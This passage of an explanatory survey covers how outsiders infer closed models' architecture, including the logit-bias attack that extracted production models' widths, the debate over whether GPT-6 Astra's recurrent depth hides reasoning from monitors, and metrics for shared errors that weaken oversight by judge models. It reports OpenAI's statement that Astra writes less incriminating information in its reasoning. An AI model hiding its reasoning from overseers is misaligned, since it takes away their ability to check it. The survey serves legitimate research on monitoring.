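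Both groups explained how to block the method, and the providers partly did so. The researchers' own account, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes notifying the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the method much more expensive but not impossible. The method didn't work on Anthropic's models because Anthropic had never offered the bias option.

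These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old and newer ones have stricter interfaces. A provider can also fake the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding small random numbers to its final vector and extra columns to its output matrix.

A model's width also doesn't reveal most of its architecture. Finlayson and colleagues noted that known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but that an MoE model could have many more. The two gpt-oss models, for example, both have a width of 2,880, although one has 21 billion parameters and the other 117 billion. Neither group saw an obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer, so it can't show how a model's attention works.

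A model's score lists can reveal something about its lineage, because two separately trained models are very unlikely to have score lists that cover the same directions. Finlayson and colleagues could match an output to the exact training checkpoint that produced it, and suggest using this to catch a company that sells someone else's open model as its own.

### Estimating size from price and speed

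A larger model needs more arithmetic per token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. An outsider can therefore try to estimate a model's size from its price and speed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Suppose a customer also finds that it generates 60 tokens per second.

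The estimate needs a known model for comparison. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that eight of NVIDIA's H800 chips running V3 and its sibling R1 wrote about 14,800 tokens per second for all users together, or 1,850 per chip. Each user received roughly 20 per second. The rest is guesswork:

1. If OpenAI keeps 80% of the price as its margin, a million output tokens cost it $10 to produce.
2. If a chip costs $4 per hour, $10 pays for 2.5 hours, or 9,000 seconds. Each chip then writes about 111 tokens per second.
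3. If OpenAI's chips are three times as fast as DeepSeek's, V3 would write 5,550 tokens per second on each. But faster replies require smaller batches, and serving each user at 60 tokens per second instead of 20 might cut the output per chip to a fifth, or 1,110.
4. Astra would then produce a tenth as many tokens per chip as V3. If the work grows in proportion to the active parameters, Astra has ten times V3's 37 billion, or 370 billion.

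Every step has plausible alternatives. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, can also raise the output per chip without changing the large model's size. The table shows the result when every guess is skewed in the same direction.

| Assumption | Middle | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 80% | 90% | 60% |
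| Price of a chip per hour | $4 | $6 | $2 |
| Chip speed compared with the H800 | 3× | 2× | 5× |
| Output per chip left after smaller batches | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Extra gain from speculative decoding | none | none | 2× |
| **Estimated active parameters** | **370 billion** | **41 billion** | **12.3 trillion** |

The largest result is 300 times the smallest, which is about the size of V3. The calculation also ignores the computation needed to read the prompt and to attend over long texts. If Astra runs some layers twice, the estimate would count those layers' parameters twice.

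The price may not reflect the cost at all. Willison notes that OpenAI charges the same for Astra as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and he calls Astra a competitor to Fable. OpenAI probably set the price to match Anthropic's, which would make the 80% margin in the first step close to arbitrary.

### Leaks

Leaks contain the most detailed claims but are the least reliable. *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, describes a GPT-6 that OpenAI supposedly launched on 14 April 2026, with 5 to 6 trillion parameters, sparse MoE layers and a context of 2 million tokens. But Astra came out on 3 September, and OpenAI compared it at launch with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The article's figures have no visible source.

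A leak deserves more weight when a news organisation has spoken to insiders and the company has to respond. This happened in September 2026 with a claim about how Astra uses its layers.

### Recurrent depth

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of blocks once. With recurrent depth, it sends the result back through the same blocks, with the same weights, one or more times before it produces a token. Such a model is also called a looped transformer. If the function $F$ stands for the whole stack and $h^{(0)}$ for a token's embedding, a model with $R$ loops computes

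$$h^{(r)} = F(h^{(r-1)}), \qquad r = 1,\dots,R$$

and reads the next token from $h^{(R)}$.

In the toy model, "barked" left the only block as (3.54, 7.77). If all three tokens go through that block again, "barked" reads updated versions of "the" and "dog" and comes out as (5.77, 8.95). The probability of "loudly" rises from 55% to 57%, and that of "at" falls from 30% to 26%.

Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 blocks twice, to explain how reusing blocks affects memory and computation. The model stores the weights of 22 blocks but does as much computation as a 44-block model. It also needs a KV cache as large as a 44-block model's, because the keys change between passes. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse. A third pass brought small gains that didn't justify the extra computation.

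Other looped models differ mainly in how often they loop. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 blocks four times. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only four blocks in the middle, and its user can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. Its scores on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, stopped improving after about eight loops, but its maths and coding scores improved with more.

Raschka also describes a 2025 study that measured memorisation and reasoning separately. Looping left the amount of stored information almost unchanged but improved performance on multi-step maths problems. If this holds at larger scales, looping would help a model reason from the facts it has but wouldn't correct any it has learned wrongly.

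Looping seems to make training more efficient. A September 2026 study compared looped and ordinary MoE models matched for computation, parameters and cache. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. A saving of that size would give a developer of frontier models a good reason to adopt the method.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

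About two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported, citing inside information, that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the next day, the article compared OpenAI's method to Huginn's and mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the method to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

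The report alarmed safety researchers because developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a model has less need to write out its intermediate steps if it can send its internal vectors, which nobody can reliably read, back to the first layer for more processing. Fortune (2026) reported that the method leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language. But a looped transformer still writes one token at a time and carries nothing more from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. The loops add hidden steps before each token, as extra layers would.

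According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on 2 September, complaining of "confused reporting" and stating that the depth of the computation behind OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't say whether Astra loops. If GPT-4 applied 100 blocks to each token (an invented figure), Astra could apply up to 200, as 50 blocks run four times, 100 run twice or 200 separate blocks run once. The essay guesses three or four loops, assuming that Astra's stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep.

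His statement also leaves open whether OpenAI could raise the number of loops later. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom the essay quotes, asked whether Astra has a "dial" that is currently set low. Published models give mixed evidence on how far the number of loops could be raised. Huginn runs with 64 loops, but in another study small looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Loopie, the largest published looped model that the essay lists, uses two. The essay's author had an AI model write this survey of the literature, so its details need checking.

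OpenAI's published safety material doesn't settle the matter either. The *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. It doesn't mention recurrent depth. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to the models becoming more capable and not to "architecture changes".

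The decline is weak evidence for looping. It happened mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative, and Raschka points out that stronger models generally write less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody takes this as a sign that Sol has a new architecture.

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops some of its layers. He cites The Information's report, the good results of looped models in research, and Pachocki's statement, but stresses that there is "no official confirmation". His judgment seems about right. Pachocki had an obvious opportunity to deny that Astra loops and addressed only its depth, but his statement would be equally true of an ordinary model with more layers.

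Some later coverage did not mention this uncertainty. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* lists recurrent depth among the model's new features, next to OpenAI's published benchmark scores. A reader would reasonably take recurrent depth for an official specification, but OpenAI has confirmed only the limit on depth.

### Confirmed, probable and unknown

The table summarises the evidence for five developers as of late 2026. "Confirmed" means the developer stated the fact, published the weights or verified a measurement. The entry for Anthropic comes from its own interpretability research, which describes Claude 3 Sonnet as a transformer with a residual stream. The evidence has such large gaps that studies comparing closed models can't test the effect of architecture.

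| Developer | Confirmed | Probable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Design of the gpt-oss models; widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002; Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Experts in the closed frontier models; recurrent depth in Astra | Size, attention design and number of loops |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer | Current Claude models are transformers that write left to right | Size, attention design, and whether the models are dense or MoE |
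| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 are MoE transformers; design of the open Gemma models | Experts in later Gemini models | Size, number of experts, and how Gemini's attention handles long texts |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 has eight large experts per MoE layer | Experts in later Grok models | Size, attention design and number of experts in current models |
| Meta | Llama 4 alternates dense and MoE layers and uses grouped-query attention | Experts in the closed models that followed | Whether those models kept anything else from Llama's design |

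## How shared errors are measured

Researchers can compare two models' errors without knowing either model's design, by asking both the same questions and recording which ones each gets wrong. This works even for closed models, whose layers outsiders can't inspect. The result depends heavily on how the researchers count shared errors, and the same two models can look closely related on one measure and only loosely related on another.

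### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It mostly reflects accuracy, because agreement rises as models improve even if their errors stay unrelated. If two models are each right on 95% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 90.25% of the questions and both pick the same wrong option on about 0.08%, so they agree on 90.3%. Two independent models that are each right half the time agree on only 33.3%.

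### One pair of models, counted out

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right. Both are wrong on 120 questions, and on 72 of those they choose the same wrong option. The table compares them with two equally accurate models whose errors are independent.

| Outcome | This pair | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 640 |
| Only one right | 160 | 320 |
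| Both wrong, same answer | 72 | 13 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 48 | 27 |

If the models erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, or 40. If each then picked one of the three wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on a third of those 40, or about 13. The number of joint errors would seldom fall outside the range from 30 to 50, so 120 joint errors are unlikely to be due to chance.

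The 72 identical wrong answers matter most to a firm that uses the second model to check the first, because comparing answers exposes an error only when they differ. The firm would miss 36% of the first model's 200 errors, compared with 7% if the models erred independently.

### Error agreement

Error agreement is the share of joint errors on which the two models give the same wrong answer:

$$\text{error agreement} = \frac{N_{\text{same wrong answer}}}{N_{\text{both wrong}}} = \frac{72}{120} = 0.60$$

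Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this measure to compare hundreds of models. A question with $k$ options has $k-1$ wrong ones, so two models that guess at random among them coincide with probability $1/(k-1)$, which is one in three for four options. If a test mixes questions of different lengths and $p_k$ is the share with $k$ options, the chance level is

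$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{k-1}$$

In one of the two multiple-choice sets that Kim and colleagues used, questions had between three and ten options and over 80% had ten, so the chance level of error agreement was 12.7%. An error agreement of 60% is almost five times chance on that set but less than twice chance on a four-option test.

Error agreement doesn't depend on how often the models fail together. Two models that are both wrong on only 5 questions and give the same wrong answer on 3 of them also score 60%, although one would be a much better check on the other than in a pair that often fails together.

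### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with each other and with people. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

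The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most there could be. Zero means the models fail together as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they fail together less often. For the example,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{720+120}{1000} = 0.84, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64+0.04 = 0.68, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.50$$

The score would be the same if the models had shared all 120 wrong answers or none of them.

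Unequal accuracy also limits the score. Suppose one model is right on 95% of the questions and the other on 80%, and the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one. They still differ on 15% of the questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.85, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.77 and error consistency is only 0.35. The weaker model gets none of the stronger model's missed questions right, yet the score makes their errors look only loosely related.

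### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$, the observed agreement is the average over all questions of

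$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

which is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For the chance level, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. With $n$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

If $n$ varies, the researcher averages $1/(n-1)$ over the questions. The final score is again $(c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}})/(1-c_{\text{exp}})$.

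Many commercial services don't return these probabilities. CAPA then works with hard answers, which means giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. For the example,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{720+72}{1000} = 0.792, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64+\frac{0.04}{3} = 0.653, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{0.139}{0.347} = 0.40$$

The next table shows how the scores change when the pattern of errors changes but both models keep an accuracy of 80%.

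| Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Error agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 72 | 79.2% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 120 | 84.0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 0 | 72.0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 40 | 68.0% | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 13 (independent) | 65.3% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Of the three measures, only CAPA depends on both how often the models fail together and which wrong answers they choose. A single number can't separate the two, so it helps to report the counts as well.

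The version with probabilities also depends on how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first question and 0.8 and 0.2 on the second. The other gives 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer is the first option on the first question and the second option on the second, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Their error consistency is 1.00, but their CAPA is 0.21 because they are unsure of their answers. Even compared with itself, the more confident model has a CAPA of only 0.49. A CAPA of 0.4 between two less confident models may therefore indicate greater similarity than 0.4 between two confident ones.

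Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, although a second model is useful only when the first one fails. This is a fair point about how to read the score, since both models were right on 80 of the 139 extra agreements in the example. But when the models' accuracies are fixed, each extra question that both get wrong requires an extra question that both get right, so those 80 follow from the 80 extra joint errors.

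### Tempting options and hard questions

The chance level for error agreement assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. The chance level for error consistency ignores which option is chosen but assumes that all questions are equally hard. CAPA's chance level makes both assumptions. Real tests violate both, since some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and some questions are harder. Kim and colleagues point this out and say that neither their measure nor CAPA allows for it.

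The effect can be large enough to produce the whole example. Suppose both models always get 667 of the 1,000 questions right. On the other 333, each is wrong with probability 0.6, independently of the other. Each model then makes about 200 errors, and both are wrong on 333 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 120 questions. Suppose also that one wrong option on each hard question attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two wrong models then coincide with probability

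$$0.75^2 + 2\times 0.125^2 = 0.59$$

which is about 71 questions. These models would have almost the same scores as the pair in the example, though all they share is a tendency to find the same questions hard and the same options tempting.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. The law firm loses the same amount whether both models write 30 days because the contract is confusing or because they learned the same bad habit. But testing whether a shared design makes errors alike requires separating the similarity specific to two models from the similarity any two models would show on the same test.

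Tieman and Markou try to do this by estimating how tempting the wrong options are from the other models in their study. They divide the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 72/280 = 0.26 in the example. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two models' error rates, the chance level is

$$\frac{e_1e_2}{e_1+e_2-e_1e_2}\;\bar h$$

where $\bar h$ is how often two wrong answers from the other models coincide. They then rescale the excess over chance as the other measures do. With $\bar h = 1/3$, the example scores 0.23. With the tempting options just described, $\bar h$ is 0.59 and the score falls only to 0.20. It doesn't fall to zero because the fraction in front of $\bar h$ still assumes that each model's errors are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. The method corrects for tempting options but not for uneven difficulty.

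### Free text and long tasks

Most work language models do isn't multiple choice. For short free answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting exact matches and setting the chance of sharing a wrong answer to zero, because there are so many possible answers. In the example, this would raise CAPA only from 0.40 to 0.42. But the chance isn't always near zero, since two models that both miss the amendment in a contract are quite likely to write 30 days, a common payment term. One may write "30 days" and the other "net 30", so the researcher also needs a rule for which answers count as the same.

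Shared errors are harder to measure in longer texts, because a summary can be wrong in one place and right in another. Goel and colleagues leave how to measure similarity between free texts as an open problem.

When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, a task may have no single final answer to compare. Error consistency can still be calculated if each task ends in success or failure, but two agents can fail the same task for unrelated reasons, one by misreading the request and the other by deleting a file. Tieman and Markou leave agents to future work and note that memory, tools and communication between agents could make differences between models larger or smaller.

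Agent tests also tend to have fewer tasks because each one takes longer. With 100 tasks and two independent models that each fail on 20, the expected number of joint failures is 4, but anything from 1 to 7 would be unsurprising, so error consistency could fall anywhere between −0.19 and 0.19 by chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend simulating independent models to find this range, because a standard formula for it turned out to be wrong.

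### Two training runs of one architecture

Suppose researchers train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data and find an error consistency of 0.50. They can't tell from that number alone whether the designs matter, because two dense models trained on the same data from different random starts would also disagree on some questions. If two dense runs also score 0.50 with each other, the change of design has made no visible difference, but if they score 0.70, it has probably made the errors less alike.

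Any claim about architecture therefore needs this same-architecture baseline, preferably for both designs, since one may vary more between runs. The models should also have similar accuracy, because unequal accuracy lowers the scores.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with copies trained from new random starts and with networks that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. Nearly all the comparisons were between models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The share of images that exactly one model of a pair got right grew in roughly that order, from new random starts to different datasets. The categories overlap, though, because a new architecture often needs new training settings too.

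Error rates don't measure whether two models make the same errors, since two runs that both fail on 12% of the images may fail on different ones. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes two image networks, each trained 250 times. The error rates of the two designs hardly overlapped, so architecture clearly affected how many images a network got wrong, but this doesn't establish whether it affected which ones.

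Researchers also need to know how much a model's answers to the same question vary, since a difference between two training runs could partly be noise from asking only once. Tieman and Markou have each model answer every question five times and compare all 25 pairings of answers for each pair of models.

Even a small experiment has fewer independent results than pairs of models, because each model appears in several pairs. Three dense and three mixture-of-experts runs give 15 pairs, 6 within a design and 9 across designs, but one run that went badly would affect 5 of the 15. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

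Released frontier models seldom provide this baseline, because developers usually publish one run of each design. Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano come close, since they share an architecture and were trained separately, but they were trained on different text. Any difference between their errors would therefore combine the effects of the random start and the data.

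## Error agreement across many existing models

Public leaderboards hold the answers of hundreds of finished models to the same questions, so researchers can compare every pair and check which shared features go with shared errors. This method covers far more models than any training experiment could. Its weakness is that models with the same design usually have other things in common, especially their ancestry.

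### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took the models' answers from two leaderboards that use MMLU questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard gave them only open-weight models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM covers models from 15 companies, including many closed models, and its questions have four options.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 |
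| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Mean error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Chance level | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

Raw error agreement is much higher on HELM than on Hugging Face, mostly because HELM's questions have fewer options. As a share of the possible excess over chance, agreement is (0.423 − 0.127)/(1 − 0.127) = 0.34 on Hugging Face and 0.40 on HELM. Some of that excess comes from wrong options that every model is prone to choose, which the chance level does not account for.

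The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own on 450 résumé-job pairs. The errors of two models of typical quality from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters, since fit is a matter of judgement.

Some pairs of models on HELM make nearly identical errors. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their joint errors, which is unsurprising because Meta built the vision model on the text model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of theirs. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and their answers differed on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. Similar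 training alone could hardly produce such a close match, so a common origin or an error in the leaderboard's records seems more likely. Either way, models listed under different companies may be related.

### The architecture coefficient

To find out which features go with shared errors, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how error agreement changes with each feature while the others stay fixed. For the Hugging Face models, the predicted error agreement of a pair is

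$$0.398 + 0.066\,C + 0.076\,S + 0.0006\,M_1 + 0.0053\,M_2 - 0.022\,D + 0.014\,A_1 + 0.013\,A_2 + 0.023\,A_1A_2$$

plus small terms for each model's size and generation. $C$ is 1 if the models come from the same company, and $S$ is 1 if they have the same base architecture. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are 1 if the first or the second model is an MoE model. $D$ is the difference in size, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies, all measured in standard deviations from the average.

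The predicted error agreement is 0.398 for two dense models of average accuracy that come from different companies, have different architectures and differ in size by an average amount. It rises to 0.474 if the models share an architecture, and to 0.540 if they also come from the same company. Together, the features used in the prediction account for 34% of the variation in error agreement between pairs.

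Taken at face value, the coefficient of 0.076 means that sharing a design makes models' errors more alike, but this reading depends on what the paper counts as a base architecture.

### Architecture or ancestry?

The paper's label for each model is the name of the program class that loads it in Hugging Face's library, such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Most of the 349 models use the class for Qwen2, Llama, Gemma 2, Mistral or Phi-3.

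Most are also derived from other models. The researchers started with the 500 most accurate of the leaderboard's 2,041 models. They kept every usable model from a major developer and up to five from each individual uploader. Individuals mostly upload fine-tuned versions of well-known models, or merges, which combine the weights of several related models. Dozens of the entries have 7.62 or 14.77 billion parameters, the exact sizes of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Two such models of the same size have the same label and largely the same weights.

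The label sometimes fails to track either design or ancestry. These examples come from the paper's list of models.

| Pair | Labels | Same block design? | Related weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it | both Qwen2 | yes | yes |
| Falcon3-10B and Llama 3.1 8B | both Llama | nearly | no |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Phi-3-medium | both Phi-3 | no, MoE and dense | probably not |
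| InternLM2.5-20B Chat and a "llamafied" InternLM2.5-20B | InternLM2 and Llama | nearly | yes |

The "llamafied" model is InternLM with its weights rearranged to fit Llama's code. The regression treats its architecture as the same as Llama 3.1's and different from InternLM's.

The coefficient is an average over all pairs with the same label, so it mixes the effects of design and ancestry. If half of these pairs had related weights and agreed on errors 0.152 more often than unrelated models do, while the other half agreed no more often than unrelated models, the average increase would be 0.076 even though a shared design had no effect. With a different split, the design could have an effect. The published regression has no variable for descent from the same base model, so it can't distinguish these cases.

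Shared ancestry probably explains most of the agreement among models with the same architecture label. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, and a merge of two Qwen2.5-14B derivatives should still miss most of what Qwen2.5-14B misses. The paper's abstract lists "shared architectures" among the drivers of similar errors, a stronger claim than the architecture label can support.

### The mixture-of-experts indicators

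The regression includes an indicator for whether each model in a pair is an MoE, but none for whether the two designs differ. It therefore doesn't directly test whether a dense model and an MoE model make different errors.

The coefficient is 0.0006 for the first model and 0.0053 for the second, with p-values of 0.84 and 0.09. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero, so neither coefficient is good evidence of an effect. Because the researchers put each pair in random order, the two coefficients estimate the same quantity, and their difference is noise.

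The indicators provide indirect evidence about mixed pairs, because very few pairs contain two MoE models. The paper doesn't count its MoE models, but judging by the names in its list, there are about eight. With 341 dense models, that would make 2,728 mixed pairs, 28 pairs of two MoE models and 57,970 dense pairs, so the indicators' coefficients come almost entirely from mixed pairs. An MoE model also seldom has the same label as a dense one, so the comparison is with dense pairs that have different labels. A dense model and an MoE model seem to agree on errors about as often as a dense Llama and a dense Qwen do.

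The coefficients are slightly positive, but they should be clearly negative if the MoE design made errors distinctive. They stay positive whether the paper measures agreement over all questions or only over those that at least one model got wrong. For the first model, the 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.007.

That interval is probably too narrow. Each MoE model appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model affects 348 rows that the regression seems to treat as independent. If the true standard error were three times as large, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.02. That would still rule out a large average difference among these models, but not a small one.

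These MoE models are also a poor sample. At least two, with "2x8B" and "34Bx2" in their names, seem to be two existing dense models joined as experts, so they would make the same errors as those models. None is as large as the MoE models that developers now use as flagships. The result is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that MoE layers alone make errors much less alike.

### A Mamba model on the leaderboard

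Goel and colleagues looked at a larger design change, from transformer to Mamba. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released 7-billion-parameter models of both types in its Falcon3 family. The researchers computed CAPA for these two models and two transformers from other developers, using both the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Pair | Base | Instruction-trained |
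|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models fit that reading, since the two Falcon models are more similar to each other than either is to a model from another developer. The instruction-trained models fit it less well, since the Falcon transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Falcon Mamba model. In both the base and instruction-trained versions, the Mamba model is also less similar to each outside model than the Falcon transformer is. If anything, these results suggest that the Mamba design makes errors somewhat less alike.

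Another possible explanation is that the instruction-trained Mamba model is less sure of its answers. CAPA falls when a model spreads its probability more evenly, so this would lower all its CAPA scores, whichever questions it missed. Scoring only the chosen options would test this. The two Falcon models also differ in quality. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues list the instruction-trained Mamba model at 34% and the transformer at 41%.

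The comparison includes only one Mamba model, without error bars, and Goel and colleagues don't show that the Falcon models were trained on the same data. A second training run of either design would help show how much of each gap is due to chance. Leaderboard questions are short compared with an 80-page contract, so they hardly test what information a recurrent state loses over long texts. A Mamba model and a transformer could make similar errors on these questions but very different ones on the contract.

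HELM could provide more evidence, because its 71 models include three of AI21's Jamba hybrids. The HELM regression has no architecture variable, since many developers don't publish their designs. But Kim and colleagues released their data, so anyone could compare the Jamba models' errors with the others' without running new tests.

### More accurate models have more similar errors

On HELM, error agreement rises strongly with accuracy. Two models of average accuracy from different companies have a predicted error agreement of 0.60. The prediction rises to 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate and falls to 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Accuracy and whether the two models come from the same company together account for 61% of the variation in error agreement between pairs.

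The same trend appears in the Hugging Face data, but shared ancestry may explain part of it. The four most accurate models there score between 70% and 73%, and the next scores 63%. All four have the Qwen2 label and 78 billion parameters, and their names suggest that they are closely related. The regression adjusts for a shared label but not for how closely two models are related.

Goel and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out pairs from the same developer. They took 130 official models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard and sorted them into five bands by accuracy. For each model, they calculated its average CAPA with models in the same band from other developers. The average rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the reasoning tasks.

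Error consistency also rose, but a measure that compares the two models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy stayed flat. The rise was steeper among instruction-trained models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

Comparing only models from different developers excludes most pairs related by fine-tuning, but the remaining models may still have been trained on the same web pages or on each other's outputs. The study also can't show whether the trend holds for unusual designs, because nearly all 130 models are dense transformers with a single stack of layers. The exceptions include Mixtral 8x7B, a Falcon Mamba model and the Flan-T5 models, which use an older design where one stack of layers processes the text and another generates the answer.

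Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the rise. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one, and this will be counted as a shared error. Suppose 3% of the questions have a wrong key and every capable model gives the true answer to them. For two models that are both marked wrong on 10% of the questions, the faulty keys would account for 30 percentage points of their error agreement. For two models both marked wrong on 40%, they would account for at most 7.5 points. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend. But questions with faulty keys would also fall in that hardest group, because capable models would be marked wrong on them.

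Two strong models can still give the same wrong answer less often than two weak ones, so the trend isn't a reason for a firm to choose weaker models for the sake of variety. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions with an error agreement of 0.52, and two strong ones are both wrong on 8% with an error agreement of 0.74. The weak pair gives the same wrong answer on 10.4% of questions and the strong pair on 5.9%. Comparing answers would therefore miss fewer errors with the strong pair, although when both strong models are wrong, their answers are less likely to differ and reveal the error.

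### What similar errors do to a checker

Similarity between models also affects how one judges another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

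Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation reflected model quality, since better models are also more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

Kim and colleagues show where this bias can come from. They used one model as the judge, with its multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. A weaker model's mistake counted as correct when the judge had made the same one, so the judge overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or with its own architecture label. In the law firm example, a judge that also defaults to 30 days would approve the faulty summary.

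Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar errors. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once they accounted for the difference in accuracy.

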